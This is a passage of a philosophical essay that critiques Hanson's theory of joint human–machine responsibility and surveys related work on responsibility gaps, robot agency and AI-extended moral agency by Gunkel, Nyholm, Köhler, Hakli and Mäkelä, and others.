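This is Hanson's best argument about causation, but it is wrong about why we treat a person as a whole. If scientists could measure exactly how much of a theft was due to the thief's genes and how much to his upbringing, we might decide to excuse him, but we would not blame his genes instead, because only he can consider whether to steal and answer for what he did. Hanson would need a similar reason to treat Eurotransplant's staff and computers as one responsible party, and the difficulty of separating their work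 is not such a reason.

Two papers offer alternatives to holding the whole responsible. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, proposes that institutions identify the judgments for which a particular person must be able to give reasons, answer challenges and correct mistakes. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) would instead give each party that helped to deploy a system a share of responsibility based on what it caused and could reasonably foresee, and assign the remainder to institutions. Ye's proposal could be unfair to someone who had little real control, so the institution would have to give that person enough time and authority to reject what the machine produced. Still, neither proposal requires an exact account of every contribution or makes the machine part of the responsible party.

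### A bicycle, a car and nuclear weapons

Hanson also argues that joint responsibility explains why the same person can have more responsibility in some situations than in others, which moral individualism cannot explain. The father who warned his daughter about driving may have given her a similar warning when she learned to ride a bicycle, but her responsibility was smaller then. If she later becomes President of the United States and can order a nuclear attack, her responsibility is much greater, although she is the same woman and still rides a bicycle and drives a car. Hanson says that individualists have to explain differences in responsibility by differences in people, and here there is only one person. On his account there are three subjects: the woman riding a bicycle, the woman driving a car and the woman able to order a nuclear attack.

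Individualists have a simpler explanation. A person can do more harm with a car than with a bicycle, and far more with nuclear weapons, so she has stricter duties of care when she uses them. Individualism allows a person's duties to change with her circumstances. A woman who borrows a thousand dollars owes more than if she had borrowed ten, but she is the same person in either case.

Hanson's explanation depends on the same consideration. As he says himself, the three agencies differ in responsibility because one can do more damage than another. Being different subjects would not by itself make them differ in this way, since two different people can be equally responsible. Once we know how much damage the woman could do in each case, we do not need three subjects to explain why she must be more careful in one than in another.

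Responsibility can also vary while the combination stays the same. A woman must take more care when she drives past a school as the children are leaving than when she drives the same car along an empty road. Hanson could add the children to the agency, but they are the people she must avoid hitting. Her duties as President do not depend on where her finger is either. They come with the office, as what Hart called role responsibility, so she has them even while she is riding her bicycle.

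### Whether joint responsibility improves conduct

Hanson ends by claiming that joint responsibility encourages "constructive, moral behavior in all contexts". He says individualism isolates people within their own bodies and makes others seem ultimately alien, even though it recognizes obligations to them. In his view, people who realize that they act together with other people and things are more likely to appreciate how much they all depend on one another. He expects this to improve how they treat each other, technology and the environment.

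This is a prediction about human psychology, and Hanson gives no evidence for it, neither a study nor an example of someone who behaved better after coming to think this way. His earlier examples of group responsibility, which include clan vengeance and a family feud, give some reason to doubt it.

There is some reason to expect the opposite. Helen Nissenbaum observed that people tend to blame the computer when things go wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, has raised a similar worry about evading blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the ethics of using drone swarms in disasters, describes how each party to an automated decision can pass responsibility to another. Designers can say they built only an early framework, managers that they relied on experts, and operators that the system acted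 by itself. Blame then tends to fall on the operator nearest the machine, who may have had little control over it.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment that gives this worry some support. When the AI had a medium degree of agency, participants gave the human lower scores on every measure if the researchers described the AI as several components instead of a single system. They did this even though nobody had told them to divide a fixed amount of responsibility. When the AI had little agency, the description made no significant difference. The experiment suggests that drawing attention to the other components can make the human seem less responsible. It does not show that people behave worse when they think of themselves as part of a larger system, because the participants were judging someone else.

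Hanson is more convincing when he asks people to notice what they are connected to. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who wrote software to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole, without considering that a patient might be underneath. A technician later set the device to table height, and it crushed a patient to death. Donald Gotterbarn, who writes about computing ethics, concluded that programmers have a moral responsibility to think about how and where people will use their work. Hanson hoped to encourage this kind of attention, but Gotterbarn considered it the programmer's duty.

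## How writers on robots and AI used and criticised the theory

Philosophers who accept the extended mind thesis face a question much like Hanson's. If some of a person's thinking happens outside the body, that person may not be solely responsible for what it leads to. Mason Cash asked in 2010 whether extended agents can be responsible, Neil Levy returned to the question in 2018, and Richard Heersmink asked it about distributed systems of people and artefacts. *The extended mind and the computational basis of responsibility ascription* considers someone who leaves part of a calculation to the environment and someone who works with a partly autonomous robot. It tries to reconcile such joint agents with common intuitions about responsibility. This work starts from how people think, whereas Hanson starts from what they need in order to act.

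Hanson himself published another chapter in 2014, *Which Came First, the Doer or the Deed?*. His theory suggests that the deed came first, contrary to what most people would say. He identifies agencies by their activities, so there must be a deed before we can say what it required and therefore who did it. This is a problem when someone is responsible for doing nothing. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown is to blame, but there is no deed from which to work out who the doer was. The same problem arises with automated systems, where operators are often accused of failing to step in.

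### The responsibility gap

In *Mind the gap*, Gunkel (2017) cites Hanson and gives the theory a more specific problem to solve. We usually treat machines as tools, so when one does harm, we hold its designer, manufacturer or user responsible. Gunkel calls this the instrumental theory of technology. He thinks it works for corkscrews and lawnmowers but not for machines that replace the user, as a self-driving car replaces the driver. In February 2016, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told Google that the agency would count the self-driving system as the driver, since nobody inside the vehicle could drive it.

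Machines that learn cause a further difficulty, which Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. Such machines change their own rules while they operate, and Matthias argued that in a growing number of cases nobody has enough control over what a machine does to be fairly held responsible for it. Gunkel's examples are AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon posted racist remarks. One of AlphaGo's creators said, "we have no idea what moves it will come up with". Microsoft first blamed a coordinated effort by some of Tay's users, then apologized for failing to anticipate them.

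Gunkel finds Microsoft's apology unsatisfying because the company accepted responsibility only for its lack of foresight, not for the tweets. But people are often to blame for a lack of foresight. Microsoft released a program that learned from strangers, and could have predicted that some of them would teach it to be offensive. AlphaGo is a better example of a machine whose makers could not predict what it would do, but its moves harmed nobody, so the only question was who deserved the credit.

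Gunkel describes three responses to the gap. One, "Instrumentalism 2.0", is to keep treating robots as tools, however sophisticated they become. He presents Joanna Bryson as its defender. She argued that people are entirely responsible for robots because they design, own and operate them. Gunkel worries that this would make companies reluctant to release machines that learn, though he admits that such caution could be good, as it is with new drugs. He also worries about how keeping sociable robots as slaves would affect people.

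Under machine ethics, people would instead build machines that behave morally and hold them at least partly accountable. Gunkel cites the corporation as a precedent, since the law treats it as a person without assuming it is conscious. He also cites Mark Coeckelbergh's objection that a robot that followed moral rules without compassion or fear would resemble a psychopath.

Hybrid responsibility is meant as a compromise between these positions. It distributes responsibility across a network of people and machines. Gunkel's leading example is Hanson's extended agency.

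Gunkel gets Hanson partly wrong. He credits Hanson with the statement that moral agency "is distributed over both human and technological artifacts", but Hanson was quoting a 2008 article by Verbeek about ultrasound scans in pregnancy. Hanson assigns responsibility to the whole and does not divide it. Gunkel also calls extended agency an elaboration of Bruno Latour's actor-network theory. Hanson did draw on that theory, but his 2009 paper cites John Law for it, not Latour, and his idea of the agent owes at least as much to Bateson's example of the blind man.

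Hanson's theory probably cannot close the responsibility gap. He accepts that nobody is responsible for completely unforeseeable consequences, and that only human beings have the awareness and freedom that responsibility requires. In a true responsibility gap, none of the people involved had enough knowledge or control. The whole has no other source of either, so by Hanson's own conditions it is not responsible. If the people should have foreseen the harm, they were negligent and there was no gap to close. Holding the whole responsible does not help in either case, which is a serious problem for Hanson because he recommends it for systems that learn.

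### Dividing responsibility and avoiding it

Gunkel likes that hybrid responsibility takes into account that nobody acts in isolation, but he has two objections. Someone must still decide which aspects of responsibility belong to the machine and which belong to everyone else. And members of a network can avoid responsibility by presenting themselves as mere instruments. At Nuremberg after the Second World War, defendants shifted responsibility to their superiors by saying that they had followed orders. When the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq became public, senior officials blamed a "few bad apples" in the lower ranks. Gunkel says that after the financial crisis of 2008 nobody could identify anyone as responsible, because banks had bundled and resold mortgages in such complicated ways.

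Hanson could reply that nobody needs to work out the machine's share, since he does not divide responsibility into shares. But after a fatal mistake at Eurotransplant, someone would still have to decide who should compensate the patient's family and whether anyone should lose their job, and we can't make these decisions about the extended agency as a whole.

The objection about evasion holds in part. A defendant who says he only followed orders claims that someone else is responsible. Hanson can deny that responsibility can be handed over in this way, because it belongs to all the participants together. The financial crisis is harder for him to answer. Gunkel complains that responsibility for the crisis spread so widely that no person or institution bore it. If responsibility belongs to the whole and not specifically to any of its parts, as Hanson wrote, this outcome follows from the theory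 even when nobody abuses it.

This danger is not limited to agencies that include machines, since none of Gunkel's three examples depends on one. Nuremberg also shows how to resist it. Under the tribunal's charter, superior orders did not free a defendant from responsibility, although they could reduce his punishment, and the judges gave a separate verdict on each man. Hanson could adopt a similar rule that belonging to a responsible whole never excuses any of its human members. This would remove the danger, but only by judging people one at a time, as moral individualists recommend.

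### Partners or instruments

Another way to close the responsibility gap is to deny that the machine acts alone. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, wrote that many ethicists see self-driving cars and autonomous weapons as independent agents, which leads some of them to worry about such gaps. He accepted that these machines are agents but argued that they act in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage them, and that these people are the ones to hold responsible. This may be the driver, if the driver has to watch the road while the car steers, or the manufacturer, if it monitors the car and keeps changing its software.

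Nyholm agrees with Hanson that people and machines act together. But Hanson treats them as one agent, while Nyholm treats them as separate agents with different roles and thinks only the human role carries responsibility. Nyholm's view lets us still ask who was supervising whom, which is usually what we want to know after an accident.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepted that current AI systems can be agents under human supervision, but denied that they collaborate with their supervisors. He argued that people use these agents as instruments, and are responsible for the results because of that use. A sheepdog, for example, can be both an agent and an instrument. The dog decides which way to run, but a shepherd who sends it to scatter a neighbour's flock is using it, and we would blame the shepherd. It would be strange to call the dog his accomplice, because it doesn't know there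 is a plan.

Köhler's view suits Hanson's examples better than Nyholm's, because people use a rope rather than collaborate with it. It also excludes a murder victim from the responsible party, because the murderers are not using the victim to kill him. But both views depend on a person who can really supervise or use the machine. A driver whose car gives her two seconds' warning before a crash can't really supervise it, and we would then have to ask who put her in that position.

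### Can a designed agent be responsible?

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, philosophers at the University of Helsinki, have argued against both responsible robots and responsible combinations of robots and people. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), began with human groups. Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. People create a group to serve some purpose of their own, and this purpose becomes the core of the group's values.
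2. The group can act only through the intentional actions of its members, who keep control over what they do.
3. The group is therefore not autonomous, because its members control both its values and its actions.
4. Only an autonomous agent can fairly be held morally responsible.
5. The group is therefore not responsible in its own right, and the ultimate responsibility lies with its members.

This argument fits a new club better than an old company, whose present staff inherited its purposes and may have little power to change them. But it works well against Hanson's simpler examples. The two conspirators and their car have no purpose except the one the conspirators chose, and the car goes where its driver steers it. If the argument is sound, responsibility belongs to the conspirators, not to the combination of conspirators and car.

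This argument works less well against a combination that includes a learning machine. Hakli and Mäkelä conceded that robots, unlike groups, eventually become able to act without continuous human control, so they added an argument about design. Engineers often answer doubts about robots by promising to build whatever ability is missing. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore granted, for the sake of argument, that a robot could have consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argued that the way it came to have these might still prevent it from being autonomous.

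Hakli and Mäkelä relied on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an extremely hard-working philosopher who came to value her work in the ordinary way. Her colleague Beth cared about other things until their dean hired brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous, although the two now share the same values. Hakli and Mäkelä compared a robot to Beth because other people gave it its values too.

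A 2025 reply in *Ethics and Information Technology* rejected this comparison. It argued that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility, and drew on a debate about free will in which philosophers imagine designed human beings. Beth and a robot do differ in an important way, because the brainwashers destroyed values that Beth already had, whereas the robot had none before its engineers built it. The robot is more like a child, who doesn't choose her first values either, and if we excused everyone whose values began with someone else, we would have to excuse almost everybody.

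Hanson does not need to take a side in this dispute. If the reply is right, a sufficiently advanced machine might one day be responsible in its own right, a possibility he set aside. But this would not make the machine and the people responsible as a single whole.

### Responsibility as a whole and in part

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, extended the argument to hybrid agents, meaning people and machines considered as one agent. They cited Hanson for the view that robots influence people's behaviour in ways that could make the robots partially responsible for the results. They objected that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partially responsible either.

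Hanson did not hold the view they attributed to him, since he denied in a footnote that machines are responsible in their own right. So neither their argument against partial responsibility nor their argument that design prevents a robot from being responsible applies to him. Their criticism applies much better to Christian Neuhäuser, whom they also cite, and who held that the machines in a hybrid agent bear some responsibility for their part in what the agent does.

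Hakli and Mäkelä also denied that a hybrid agent could be responsible as a collective. This does contradict Hanson, and the argument about groups gives their denial some support. His best reply is that a combination of people and machines differs from a group of people, because machines may contribute things that none of the people controls. But the more the machines do without human control, the less the result depends on the people's awareness and freedom, which were supposed to make the whole responsible.

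The two Helsinki philosophers also identify three forms of argument for sharing responsibility between people and machines, and consider all of them invalid. One starts from the fact that abilities such as autonomy come in degrees. But a machine with a little autonomy need not have a little responsibility, because responsibility may begin only at a certain level. Another starts from responsibility gaps. But if no human being is responsible for some harm, a machine need not be responsible either. Perhaps nothing is, as when lightning strikes a house.

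The remaining argument starts from extended agency and can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a machine must be partly responsible because it belongs to a responsible whole. That is invalid, but Hanson did not argue this way. He argued that the whole is responsible because it carried out the deed. As the murder example showed, this follows only given a principle that his own exceptions refute. The charge of invalidity therefore does apply to Hanson, though not because he assigned part of the blame to the machine.

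The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* is more sympathetic to the idea that a whole can be responsible. It considers a case in which Boeing comes to include AI agents as well as people. The company could still understand moral matters, because its human members would. But it would be culpable for an action only if it could apply that understanding to the action, which requires humans to play an appropriate part in bringing the action about. Without their involvement, the company might not be culpable, however bad the action was.

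Hanson's theory needs a condition of this kind. He says that an agency must have a human component because that is where the will is, but he doesn't say what the human must be able to do. A clerk who starts a program every morning but has no power over its decisions is a human component, yet her presence doesn't make those decisions any more responsible than if the program started by itself.

### Tools that change the person

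Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, including Hakli and Mäkelä, ask in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (2025) how a machine might change what its user is responsible for. They start from Clark and Chalmers's extended mind thesis and do not cite Hanson. They discuss "AI-extenders", devices that do a substantial part of their user's thinking. One example is a navigation app that a taxi driver always follows. She finds her way around the city expertly with the app but would be nearly helpless without it.

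In their notation, an extended agent, A[E], is a person, A, joined to an extender, E. They distinguish this from a collective agent, A+E, in which a person and a machine work together. The extender is not autonomous, so using it is not collaboration. Hanson's extended agency covers both arrangements, because he tests only whether the person could have managed without the machine.

Telakivi and colleagues say that moral agents can make free choices, can consider what they ought to do in light of moral reasons, and are motivated and able to act on their conclusions. They then imagine people whose devices help them meet these conditions. Mari cannot control her impulses well enough to choose freely until she wears a shirt that improves her self-control. Riku often fails to notice that he has upset someone, but a helmet that recognizes emotions lets him take other people's feelings into account.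 Lisa knows what she ought to do but is too depressed to do it, and a pump that releases chemicals into her body strengthens her motivation. The devices are hypothetical, but the technology for many of them already exists.

In other cases, the device does damage. Reko's digital assistant plans his days so thoroughly that he no longer makes his own choices. Jari's memory aid gives him vivid memories of things that never happened, and he begins to make moral decisions because of them. Sari buys a device that tells her the right thing to do, but loses the motivation to do it because the device's prompts don't feel like her own.

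Telakivi and colleagues note that we readily say Riku and his helmet together form a moral agent, but that Reko is a moral agent whom his assistant has impaired. They defend this difference by saying that whatever gives an agent its moral capacities is part of the agent, which includes the helmet but not the assistant.

This makes the boundary of the agent depend on what the device does for the person. It improves on Hanson's test, which would count both the helmet and the assistant as parts of an agent. But we may not need to move the boundary at all. A short-sighted driver can be responsible for noticing pedestrians only if she has her glasses, yet we hold her responsible, not her and the glasses. We can say the same about Riku. The helmet gives him information he did not have before, and he can now be blamed for ignoring it.

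The cases also show that a tool can reduce a person's responsibility, whereas the car and the nuclear weapons in Hanson's examples only add to it. Reko's assistant enables him to do more, but he is less responsible for what he does with it. Hanson could explain this by saying that Reko is no longer free, so the combination of Reko and his assistant is not free either. This is a good explanation, but it depends entirely on what has happened to Reko.

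How much we should excuse Reko also depends on how he came to rely on the assistant. Telakivi and colleagues say it matters whether users chose the device and knew the risks, and that people may find it hard to stop because such devices can be addictive and unused abilities fade. If Reko's employer made him use the assistant, he has a strong excuse. If he noticed early on that it was taking over his life and kept using it because it was convenient, he is more like someone who drinks before driving, and he can be blamed for that decision even if he had little control afterwards.
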